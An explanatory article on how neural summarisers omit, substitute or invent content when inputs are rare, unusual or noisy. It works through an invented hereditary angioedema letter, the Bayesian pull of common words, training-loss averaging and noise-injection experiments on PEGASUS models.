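# How neural summarisers fail on rare and unusual inputs

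## What makes an input unusual for a summariser?

A neural summariser is a computer model that has learned from examples how to turn a longer text or conversation into a shorter one. People use summarisers to condense news, research papers, meetings and medical records. Summarisers are a kind of learned compressor, a model trained to produce a smaller representation of something, from which a person or another model must recover the content. Some image and sound codecs (programs that pack a picture or a recording into fewer bits and unpack it again) are learned compressors too. Summarisers are also communication models, meaning models that change a message on its way from a sender to a receiver. Medical scribes, which turn the recording of a consultation into a draft of the doctor's note, are another example of communication models.

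These models all learn from large collections of mostly common cases. When the input is rare or odd, the summary may omit the unusual part, replace it with something more ordinary, or add material that was never in the source. Someone who reads only the summary usually cannot detect these errors.

### How a summariser writes

Most current summarisers run on a language model, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the textbook's model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but a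 12-word German sentence in the textbook takes 27. A rare drug name such as icatibant is probably split into several tokens.

A summariser does the same thing with a document in its context. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, write the probability of a summary *y*, given a document *x*, as a product over tokens:

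$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here *y_t* is the token at position *t*, *y_{<t}* is the tokens before it, and *T* is the length of the summary. Each factor depends on the document and the summary so far, so an early wrong word becomes part of the context for every later one. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers it computes with) to make the human-written summaries in the training set as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether a summary is true or for what a particular reader needs to know.

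Developers commonly build a summariser in one of two ways. The first is fine-tuning, in which they take a model that has already learned from general text and train it further on pairs of documents and summaries. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a Google model from 2020, on XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the single sentence that introduced it (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Process-Oriented Automatic Text Summarization*). The second, now the usual one, is to prompt a general large language model (LLM) for a summary. Such a model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then instruction-tuned on hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) dates the LLM stage of the field from GPT-3, a model with 175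 billion parameters.

Summaries can also be extractive, made of sentences copied from the document, or abstractive, made of newly written ones. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. Zhang and colleagues call extractive summaries "inherently faithful" and warn that abstractive systems are prone to invention. They are right, but an extractive system can still leave out the most important sentence.

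### Familiar, rare and out-of-distribution

The training distribution is the range of texts a model learned from, together with how often each kind occurs. An input that resembles those texts is in-distribution, and one that doesn't is out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD input is "near" OOD if it differs a little and "far" OOD if it differs in kind. A rare input is of a kind that occurs in the training data, but rarely, so strictly speaking it is still in-distribution.

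The line between near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is a matter of judgement. For a summariser trained on BBC news, Ren and colleagues counted other publishers' news as near and dialogues and forum posts as far, and checked this grouping against how many word sequences the datasets share. Researchers who work on classifiers draw the line differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes near OOD inputs as close in meaning but from an unseen category, such as a dog breed absent from training. A summariser has no list of categories, so comparing document types suits it better.

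For a model fine-tuned on XSum, one can check whether an input is unusual by looking at the dataset, which is public. This is harder for general LLMs, because their training data are so broad that the boundary between inside and outside "became blurry", as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) puts it. In a position paper, *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that training happens in stages, each with its own distribution, and that many developers disclose little or nothing about the pretraining text. They therefore define an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) for a stage if it is improbable under that stage's data, and OOD for the model if this holds for some stage that matters to the task. For example, a coding instruction in a strange format might be probable under the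 pretraining data but improbable under the instruction-tuning data. If the model then fails, it fails at following the instruction, and more knowledge would not have helped.

To be sure that an input is unusual for a model, researchers need to know what was in its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of stories generated by GPT-4, and then put typing errors into a controlled share of the words. It used these stories because the originals should contain no typing errors. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images together with text, could verify that its test cases were out-of-distribution (OOD) only for models with open training data, so it excluded every model with in-house data. Outsiders cannot run this check on a commercial system whose developer keeps the training data private.

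Even a full list of a summariser's training texts would not quite show which inputs are unusual for it, because a document missing from the list can still be familiar. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a model may predict an unseen text well because the text resembles common phrases and structures the model saw in training.

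For general LLMs, "rare" is usually a safer description than "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web-scale training text as following a steep power law, in which a small part of the knowledge appears very often and most of it appears infrequently. Testers can measure rarity when the training corpus is open. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention the people or things in a question and its answer, and found that accuracy depended on this count for models of that time with up to 176 billion parameters. Without an open corpus, testers need a stand-in, such as how uncommon a disease is in the population, but this is a rough measure because some rare diseases have a large literature.

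### A letter about a swelling

The letter that follows is an invented example. The patient does not exist, but the medicine is real.

> Dear Dr Hale,
>
> Mrs K., 34, has hereditary angioedema type 1. On 3 March she came to our emergency department with swelling of the lips and tongue and a hoarse voice, five hours after a tooth extraction. She had no hives or itching. The ambulance crew suspected an allergic reaction and gave adrenaline, an antihistamine and a corticosteroid. None of them helped, and the swelling spread. We gave icatibant 30 mg under the skin. The swelling began to ease after about an hour and had gone by the next morning. Mrs K. must not take ACE inhibitors for her blood pressure. She now keeps two doses of icatibant at home.

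Hereditary angioedema is a genetic condition that causes attacks of swelling. *The International/Canadian hereditary angioedema guideline* (Betschel, Binkley and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of its main forms, of which type 1 is the most common, at about 1 in 50,000. The swelling comes from bradykinin, a substance that makes small blood vessels leak. Adrenaline, antihistamines and corticosteroids treat allergic swelling, which arises through a different mechanism, and according to the guideline, clinicians should avoid them for hereditary angioedema. Icatibant blocks the receptor that bradykinin acts on. ACE inhibitors, a widely prescribed class of blood-pressure drugs, slow the breakdown of bradykinin and can set off attacks.

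The ambulance crew in the letter did nothing strange. *Physician Awareness of Hereditary Angioedema* (Sevimli, Bayrak Durmaz and Altıner, 2026) notes that emergency staff may still give allergy treatment while the diagnosis is uncertain. *Hereditary angioedema* (Zacek, 2022) presents a similar real case, in which a 13-year-old took an antihistamine for badly swollen hands and forearms without apparent improvement. The patient recovered after an infusion of C1 inhibitor, the protein that most patients with the condition lack.

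An input can be unusual in four ways, which the letter helps to distinguish. The letter's content is rare, since few patients have this disease and few documents mention icatibant, but its wording is ordinary. An input is idiosyncratic if its wording, speech or structure is particular to one person or a small group. Examples would be the same facts typed by Dr Hale's colleague in a private shorthand, or told by Mrs K. in a strong dialect to a medical scribe. An input can also contain foreign material, such as a hospital's legal disclaimer or three lines of another patient's blood results in the middle of the letter. Every sentence about Mrs K. would be as easy to process as before, but the summariser would have to leave out the text that does not belong.

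An input can also be unusual because it combines familiar facts in an unfamiliar way. Tongue swelling and adrenaline are both common topics, but tongue swelling that adrenaline does not relieve is much less common. Ren and colleagues cite a parallel from image recognition, where a classifier that reliably finds cows can miss one in front of a background it has not seen with cows before. Wang and colleagues use the term "compositional shift" for something slightly wider, an input that differs from the training data in several respects at once. Their example is a clinician asking about a novel drug in a novel patient population, whereas every element in the cow and adrenaline examples can be familiar.

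How unusual the letter is also depends on the model. For a summariser fine-tuned on BBC news, the whole document is far OOD. A general LLM was almost certainly pretrained on some articles about hereditary angioedema, so for that model the letter is a rare input, and any trouble would come from the much larger number of texts in which a swollen tongue means an allergy. That larger number is a guess about the training data, but medical evidence gives it some support. Moldovan, Bara and colleagues (2018) state in *Consequences of Misdiagnosed and Mismanaged Hereditary Angioedema Laryngeal Attacks* that most angioedema in emergency departments is the histamine-driven kind that allergies cause. Doctors also confuse the hereditary disease with an allergy. Sevimli and colleagues surveyed 350 physicians at one Turkish hospital, and only 34% knew that adrenaline is not indicated in an attack of the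 hereditary disease.

Rarity in training also differs from rarity within one document. Jin and colleagues recount that Hans Peter Luhn produced the earliest automatic summaries in the 1950s by choosing sentences according to the frequency of their key words, on the idea that a text is about whatever it mentions repeatedly. In the letter, "swelling" occurs three times and "icatibant", which must be very rare in any general collection, occurs twice. The failure of the allergy drugs is reported once, in the sentence "None of them helped", and all four words are among the most common in English. Counting either rare or repeated words would therefore miss the sentence that the next doctor most needs. More training text about the disease might make "icatibant" easier to handle, but it is less clear that it would teach a model to keep a short, plain remark that appears once.

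### Omission, substitution and hallucination

Here is a bad summary of the letter, also invented:

> Mrs K., 34, came to the emergency department on 3 March with an allergic reaction after a tooth extraction. Her lips and tongue were swollen and her voice was hoarse. She received adrenaline, an antihistamine and a corticosteroid, and the swelling had gone by the next morning. She carries an adrenaline auto-injector.

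The summary contains all three errors. "Allergic reaction" is a substitution, because it replaces a rare detail of the source with a more common one. The auto-injector is a hallucination, because the source does not support it. Icatibant, the warning about ACE inhibitors and the failure of the three allergy drugs are omissions, because they matter to the reader but are missing from the summary.

In the third sentence, the letter supports both the claim that Mrs K. received those three drugs and the claim that the swelling had gone by the next morning, but together they suggest that the drugs worked. A claim-by-claim check of faithfulness could pass this sentence, because faithfulness concerns only what is in the output. Omission also depends on the reader, unlike the other two errors. Every summary leaves things out, and nobody would need the date of the tooth extraction, but a family doctor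 about to treat Mrs K.'s blood pressure would need the line about ACE inhibitors.

A hallucination is a statement that the source doesn't support, even if it is true. Mrs K. might well have an auto-injector in her handbag, but the letter gives no grounds for saying so. Human writers hallucinate in this sense too. Zhang and colleagues print a news article about the tightrope walker Nik Wallenda beside its human-written reference summary, which says that his great-grandfather fell to his death in 1978. The year is correct but still counts as a hallucination, because the article as printed there gives the place and his great-grandfather's age, 73, without the year.

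Substitution deserves its own name, even though one could describe it as an omission plus a hallucination. The summary looks complete because it has a diagnosis where the reader expects one, so nothing prompts the reader to check the letter again. A wrong diagnosis is dangerous with this disease. Betschel and colleagues cite a study in which 63 of 201 undiagnosed patients died (31.4%), compared with 7 of 527 diagnosed patients (1.33%). Moldovan and colleagues describe four patients who suffocated after clinicians failed to recognise or properly treat the swelling in their throats.

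ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, is a poor guard against any of this. Lin (2004) introduced it to count the words, word pairs and longer sequences that a machine summary shares with one or more human-written reference summaries. It does not use the source document. If the reference reads "The swelling did not respond to adrenaline", the dangerous sentence "The swelling did respond to adrenaline" contains six of its seven words, while the correct "Adrenaline had no effect" contains one.

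## Why does training on common cases hurt rare ones?

Training scores a summariser much as ROUGE does, by adding up small errors over a great many words and documents. Developers look for the parameters, written *θ*, that give the lowest average loss over *N* training examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here *ℓ_i* is the loss on example *i*, a number that is high when the model does badly on that example. If a share *r* of the examples is rare, the average is a weighted sum:

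$$L = (1-r)\,L_{\text{common}} + r\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

### An average over 10,000 documents

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 documents, 100 of which describe rare conditions, and the loss is 1 for a bad summary and 0 for a good one. If the model fails on 1% of the common documents and 40% of the rare ones, it produces 99 + 40 = 139 bad summaries, or 1.39%. If it failed on every rare document, the total would be 199, or 1.99%. The average loss would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, even though every patient with a rare condition would have a bad summary.

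An average can also stay the same when a model does better on one group and worse on the other. A second model with 39 failures on common documents and 100 on rare ones also scores 1.39%. With one fewer failure on common documents, it would have the lower loss, and training would favour it.

None of this means a model must do badly on rare cases. A model that handles both groups well has a lower loss than one that does badly on either, so the harm requires a shortage, such as too few rare examples to learn from or too few parameters to store everything. Real training also uses a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss is about 0.01 (in natural logarithms) when that probability is 0.99, and about 6.9, almost 700 times as much, when it is 0.001. Rare failures therefore influence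 training more than the number of bad summaries would suggest.

The loss is also averaged over the tokens within each summary. In a 50-token summary of Mrs K.'s letter, the choice between "hereditary" and "allergic" may come down to one or two tokens. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which concerns models that copy data into program code, argues that a low average loss per token does not guarantee a fully correct output. If each token has a small chance *ε* of error, the chance of a flawless output of *T* tokens is roughly (1 − *ε*)^*T*. With an *ε* of 0.001, that is 90% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. Summaries are short, so evenly spread errors would do them little damage, but the errors may be concentrated on the few rare tokens.

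### The pull of the prior

A model sometimes has to write a word when its evidence is incomplete. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the rare word is the right one, given the evidence *e*:

$$\frac{P(\text{rare}\mid e)}{P(\text{common}\mid e)} = \frac{P(e\mid \text{rare})}{P(e\mid \text{common})}\times\frac{P(\text{rare})}{P(\text{common})}$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the evidence fits the rare word than the common one. The second, the prior odds, compares how often each word occurs, regardless of the evidence.

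A medical scribe might be taking notes at Mrs K.'s next consultation when a cough covers most of the word "icatibant". The doctor's saying "icatibant" would produce the remaining sound 20 times as often as her saying a certain common drug name. In the training data, though, the common name appears in this context 999 times for every "icatibant". The odds of "icatibant" are therefore 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%, so the scribe writes the common drug name.

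If the aim is to be right as often as possible, this is the best guess. It is right for 98% of patients and wrong for the other 2%, who take icatibant.

The prior odds depend on context. If the doctor had just mentioned hereditary angioedema, the two words might be equally likely beforehand, and the same garbled sound would make "icatibant" about 95% likely. Context can also favour the more common treatment. Once a summariser has written "allergic reaction", an adrenaline auto-injector is more probable than the letter alone would make it.

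A clearly typed letter provides much stronger evidence. Hardly anyone types "icatibant" while meaning another drug, so the likelihood ratio might be a million to one. Combined with the same prior of 1 to 999, that gives the rare word a probability of 99.9%. Clear evidence should therefore overwhelm the prior, and the pull towards common words should do harm only when the model reads the source imperfectly or gives it too little weight. How often this happens with clear text has to be measured.

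### Does clear evidence win?

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used Bayes' rule to predict that a language model would often miss the right answer when that answer is improbable text. They argued that even when an input allows only one right answer, the model estimates the likelihood imperfectly, so several answers remain possible and the more probable text has an advantage. They claimed only that a model should behave as if it calculated a prior and a likelihood, not that it does so internally.

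They tested this on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one solution, so it should make no difference whether that solution is a likely sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. For putting a reversed list of words back in order, the figures were 97% and 53%. A later review from an overlapping group, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, and 17% of the time when it was 29.

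Some of the errors replace an unlikely word with a likelier one. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one, and encoded the result in the cipher. In "building a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 replaced "owl" with "own", and in a message calling for collaboration with "otters", it wrote "others". Both models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. The less well a model had learned a cipher, the more its answers differed from the message, and sometimes it produced a famous quotation instead.

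In the cipher tasks, the probability of the output also mattered more than the probability of the input. Summarising is a very different task, so this may not carry over, but if it does, a rare word is riskier for a model to write than to read.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, so it was an early test of whether reasoning removes the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it several of the same tasks. It did far better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. The earlier gap between common and rare versions of a task, such as sorting words alphabetically and in reverse, had mostly disappeared. It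 came back when the researchers made the sorting harder by using only words that begin with the same letter.

Models can make these errors even when they read the input correctly. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on similar tasks. In one example it decoded a message letter by letter, correctly listed i, n, f, i, d, e, l, and then answered "infield", a likelier word. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt improved accuracy considerably on some of the tasks. So did light fine-tuning of selected layers, even for answers that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. Both results suggest that the model had worked out the right answer but gave it too little weight.

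### Familiar problems with one detail changed

A summariser's input is closer to a familiar story with one detail changed than to a cipher. Researchers have tested newer models on inputs of this kind.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that they needed a different solution. One puzzle resembles Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits, except that the rabbits are "permanently infertile". A reasoning model changed this to temporarily infertile and solved the original problem instead. The researchers found such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

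They also compared an older reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 34 altered competition problems. Counting only attempts in which the model had apparently registered the new condition, the reasoning model scored 49% and its counterpart 59%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning makes things worse, but it does count against the idea that reasoning reliably fixes the problem.

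The best recent evidence comes from riddles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants found the genuine riddles harder, solving 50.5% of them and 80.5% of the altered ones.

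All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, although the drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. When a model could reproduce a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is direct evidence that familiarity with a common case can hurt performance on a rare variant of it. Mrs K.'s letter is a similar variant, an allergy story in which the allergy drugs fail.

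The nine models might be more accurate with extended reasoning, which none of them used in this test. The riddles also came with a question. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, similarly suggests that models fall back on the answer that would be right in most similar-sounding situations, even when they know enough to do better. Its examples include nearby errands that require bringing the car, so the usual advice to walk is wrong.

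Some evidence also suggests that a stronger prior leads to more errors on unusual text. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a small model that reads text in images. The researchers improved its language ability by training it to imitate another model. The improved model failed on 11 of 50 images of meaningless text, reading "PEAEC" as "peace", for example, while a version with a weaker language prior failed on 4. It also misread nine handwriting samples that the other version read correctly. The researchers' explanation is that the prior has more influence when letters are unclear, as Bayes' rule would predict. This doesn't explain every error, since the model also read "beer" as "6er", which is not a more common word.

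A model can misread clear text for reasons unrelated to rarity. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings that fitted easily into their context. All three failed on a substantial share, and on longer strings their accuracy often fell well below 50%. The strings were deliberately repetitive, and accuracy dropped as the repetition increased. The researchers attribute the failures to how these models represent position. To find its place in the source, a model seems to look for a stretch of text similar to what it has just written, and in a repetitive string many stretches match.

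This failure should not affect a single sentence about icatibant, but it might affect a long column of nearly identical blood results, whether the values are common or rare. The experiment matters for the Bayesian argument because it shows that we can't assume a frontier model in 2026 reads whatever is clearly written in its input.

### Frequency and knowledge of facts

A summariser also relies on background knowledge, which is weaker for topics that were rare in training. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, the accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model from 2022, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant training documents increased from 10 to 10,000.

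The researchers also tested whether having fewer relevant documents causes worse answers, or whether rare facts are simply harder. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions from the training data, and trained a second model on the remainder. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. People, who could consult the relevant Wikipedia page, did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which is further evidence that those questions were not harder.

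The researchers then extended the trend line for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare questions. Newer results support a more optimistic view of scale. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished storing a fact from recalling it. In their terms, a model has encoded a fact if it can usually produce the fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. The model knows the fact if it can also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction.

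GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Larger models encoded more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share that a model had failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall was weaker. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro, without thinking | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
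|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled, among encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

Letting the model think before answering reduced the gap in recall to 12.5 points. So scale and reasoning have removed much of the effect, at least for facts on Wikipedia, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge are relatively prominent. Medical reference works cover hereditary angioedema, but one hospital's unusual treatment protocol may not appear in the training data at all.

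This may matter less for a summariser, which works from a source text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that the penalty for rare facts disappeared when models of the GPT-Neo family were given the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. Accuracy was slightly higher on the rare facts than on the common ones. This is encouraging for tasks such as finding a rare term like icatibant in a letter.

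But those models had a question to guide them, whereas a summariser isn't asked whether the adrenaline helped. To keep the sentence "None of them helped", it must treat the sentence as important, which requires the background fact that swelling which resists adrenaline is probably not an allergy. Current frontier models have very likely encoded this fact, but the results on recall give some reason to doubt that they use it unprompted. However, the letter names the disease in its first sentence, which should help.

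### Paying in length or in truth

Even a model that had read and weighed everything correctly would have to leave something out. Information theory describes this constraint in terms of code length. If a message has probability *p*, the best possible code spends

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits on it. A message with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a message with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10. This is the same quantity as the training loss on a token, apart from the base of the logarithm. A language model with a low average loss is therefore also a good compressor of typical text, with short codes for common phrases and long ones for rare phrases.

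Now suppose that the compressor's probabilities, *q*, differ from the true frequencies, *p*. The average number of extra bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If half the patients at a specialist clinic have hereditary angioedema and half have an allergy, the ideal code uses 1 bit per diagnosis. A compressor that gives the hereditary disease a probability of 1 in 1,000 uses almost no bits for "allergy" and about 10 for "hereditary angioedema", an average of nearly 5. Its files are almost five times as long as they need to be, but because the compressor is lossless, it still recovers every diagnosis exactly.

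A lossy compressor may change the message to save space. With the same wrong prior and a tight limit on length, it saves the most space by writing "allergy" for everyone. The files are tiny, but half the diagnoses are wrong, whereas the lossless compressor's bad prior only made its files longer. A summariser is also lossy. Its limit is in words rather than bits, and a rare diagnosis often takes more words to explain than a common one.

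The model's parameter count and the length of the summary both limit how much information a summariser can carry. A larger model eases the parameter limit, as the Gemma 3 figures show, but the summary still has to be short because the reader asked for a short one.

Which details a summary should include depends on how bad it would be to omit each one. Suppose a summary of Mrs K.'s letter has room for one more sentence, which could give either the date of the attack or the warning against ACE inhibitors. Out of 1,000 readers of such letters, 300 would want the date, and 5 would prescribe an ACE inhibitor unless warned. If every unmet need counts the same, the summary should include the date (300 to 5), but if a dangerous prescription counts 100 times as much as a missing date, it should include the warning (500 to 300).

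Developers can build such weights into training, and testers can use them in scoring. In the example of the 10,000 documents, the first model made 99 common and 40 rare errors, and the second made 39 and 100, so the two were tied. If each rare error counts 50 times, the first model scores 99 + 2,000 = 2,099 and the second 39 + 5,000 = 5,039, so training would strongly favour the first. The drawback is that the 100 rare documents carry a third of the total weight, and a model may memorise them without learning anything that transfers to other rare cases.

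Heavy weights can also make a scribe write rare drug names wrongly when the evidence is poor. In the cough example, the odds were about 50 to 1 against "icatibant". If missing a rare drug counts slightly more than 50 times as much as missing a common one, the best guess becomes "icatibant", and the scribe will write it into the notes of about 50 patients who take something else for every one who takes it. A scribe that can write "drug name inaudible" can avoid both mistakes.

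## What goes wrong inside the model when the input is unfamiliar?

An unfamiliar input can make a summariser fail when it processes the input or when it generates the summary. An experiment on now-outdated models helps show how both happen. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) took ordinary documents and added material that did not belong in them, which they call noise. The documents came from four datasets: BBC articles (XSum), other news stories (CNN/DailyMail), chat conversations (SAMSum) and Reddit posts (Reddit TIFU). On each dataset they fine-tuned three sizes of PEGASUS, the Google model that Ren and colleagues also used, with 50, 200 and 500 million parameters.

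The researchers inserted lines of Python code, emojis, web addresses or random sentences from other web pages between the sentences of each test document. These insertions made up 5% to 50% of the resulting text, and more noise nearly always lowered the score. The worst loss came when code made up half of the text. The smallest XSum model's score on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, fell from 43.4 to 31.5.

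Larger models were not generally safer. The table shows how many ROUGE-1 points the models lost when half of the text was noise.

| Dataset and noise | 50 million parameters | 200 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, code | 11.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| SAMSum, random sentences | 10.8 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Reddit TIFU, code | 6.1 | 8.0 | 7.1 |

Code barely affected the largest XSum model, but random sentences lowered its score by 6.3 points. Perhaps a line of Python is easier to recognise as out of place in a news article than a stray English sentence. That can't fully explain the difference, since code did a lot of harm on Reddit. Emojis and web addresses did less damage on average than code and random sentences, and the researchers suspect that some of them had appeared in the models' training data. Three lines of another patient's blood results in Mrs K.'s letter would resemble the random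 sentences more than the code, because they look like something a medical letter should contain.

### Falling back on stock phrases

Many of the bad summaries were identical. When Krishna and colleagues put code into XSum articles, the 200-million-parameter model produced a single full stop 145 times, "A chronology of key events:" 108 times and "All images are copyrighted." 62 times. For the clean versions of the same articles, the counts were 1, 0 and 7.

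The copyright notice came from the training data, where it was the reference summary for 39 articles. On those pages, the notice presumably replaced the usual introductory sentence. The model had therefore learned, correctly, that the notice is sometimes the expected summary.

Thirty-nine is a tiny share of roughly 200,000 training articles, but nearly every other reference summary occurs only once. If a model can extract nothing useful from a document *x*, all it has left is how often each summary *y* occurs across documents in general:

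$$p(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

By this measure, the copyright notice has a probability of about 1 in 5,000, compared with about 1 in 200,000 for a typical reference summary. The notice is wrong for almost every article, yet it is one of the most probable complete sentences the model could write. This is an extreme case of the prior's influence described in the previous section, because the model has no evidence from the input to counter it.

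Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the model falls back to behaving like one with no document to condition on. The evidence is limited. Repeated bad summaries appeared on XSum and Reddit but not on the other two datasets, and only some of those summaries were reference summaries in the training data. One stock phrase, "i'm an idiot.", even dropped from 22 cases to 15 on noisy Reddit posts.

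Stock phrases also explain only a small part of the damage. The five most common outputs on noisy XSum articles appeared 329 times in total. If the validation set behind these counts was about as large as the study's XSum test set, which had 7,516 articles, the five phrases made up about 4% of the summaries.

A milder failure may be more typical, in which the model falls back on a generic sentence. From a clean article on official figures for February, the model wrote that activity in Britain's industrial and construction sectors had slowed. After the researchers added web addresses to the article, it wrote, "Here are some of the highlights from the latest economic data for the UK." That sentence is faithful to the article but omits all the news. The equivalent for Mrs K. would be "This letter describes a visit to the emergency department."

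A doctor who received either that sentence or a copyright notice as a summary would at least know to read the original letter. A prompted LLM has no single set of reference summaries to fall back on, so its common outputs could look much more like real summaries. Given a letter about a swollen tongue, it might write a fluent, typical account of an allergic reaction.

### Corrupted reading and distracted writing

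PEGASUS has two parts, and noise can disrupt either. The encoder reads the document and gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The encoder uses attention to compute each embedding partly from the surrounding tokens, so "attack" can have different embeddings in a medical letter and a war report. The decoder then writes the summary. For each token it writes, it combines the encoder's embeddings, giving more weight to those that seem relevant.

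In the first kind of harm, which Krishna and colleagues call corruption, the noise changes the embeddings of the good words around it. In the second, which they call distraction, the decoder gives some of its weight to the noise. If another patient's blood results appeared in the middle of Mrs K.'s letter, corruption might make it unclear which treatments "None of them helped" refers to, and distraction might put the other patient's potassium level into her summary.

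The researchers found signs of corruption by measuring how far the embeddings of the clean text were from those of normal training documents, relative to general web text. Adding noise moved the clean text's embeddings further from those of the training documents, by an amount that depended on the dataset and the noise.

To separate the two causes, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what the part was doing:

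1. The encoder read the whole noisy document, so any corruption took place as usual.
2. The researchers deleted the embeddings of the noise, whose position they knew.
3. The decoder wrote a summary from the remaining embeddings.

The decoder no longer had access to the noise, so it could not be distracted by it. Any improvement over the summary normally produced from the noisy input should therefore measure the effect of distraction, and any remaining loss should come from corruption.

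On XSum and SAMSum, deleting the noise helped most, though it recovered only part of the lost quality. On CNN/DailyMail, it helped with none of the four kinds of noise, which suggests corruption. On Reddit, deleting web addresses or random sentences made the summaries worse than leaving them in.

The Reddit result suggests that the decoder was getting something useful from the embeddings of the noise. The encoder may have stored information about the good words at those positions, or a document with gaps may itself be unfamiliar to a decoder that wasn't trained on such documents. Either would mean that the ablation does more than remove distraction, so it supports the existence of both causes but doesn't show how much each contributes. Some of the harm is done by the time the model has processed the noise, so it is better to remove the noise beforehand, as a sentence filter by the same researchers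 does.

Most current LLMs use a single network, with no separate encoder, to read the document and write the summary. Each token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. A legal disclaimer at the end of a letter therefore can't corrupt the embeddings of the sentences above it, though it can still draw attention away from those sentences while the model writes the summary. A disclaimer at the top could do both. We can infer this from the design of the networks, but not how large the effects are in a frontier model.

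### Rare words in pieces

Mrs K.'s letter is difficult even without foreign material, because it contains a rare word. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of building this vocabulary, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Rare words stay split into several tokens because the method merges only the most frequent pairs.

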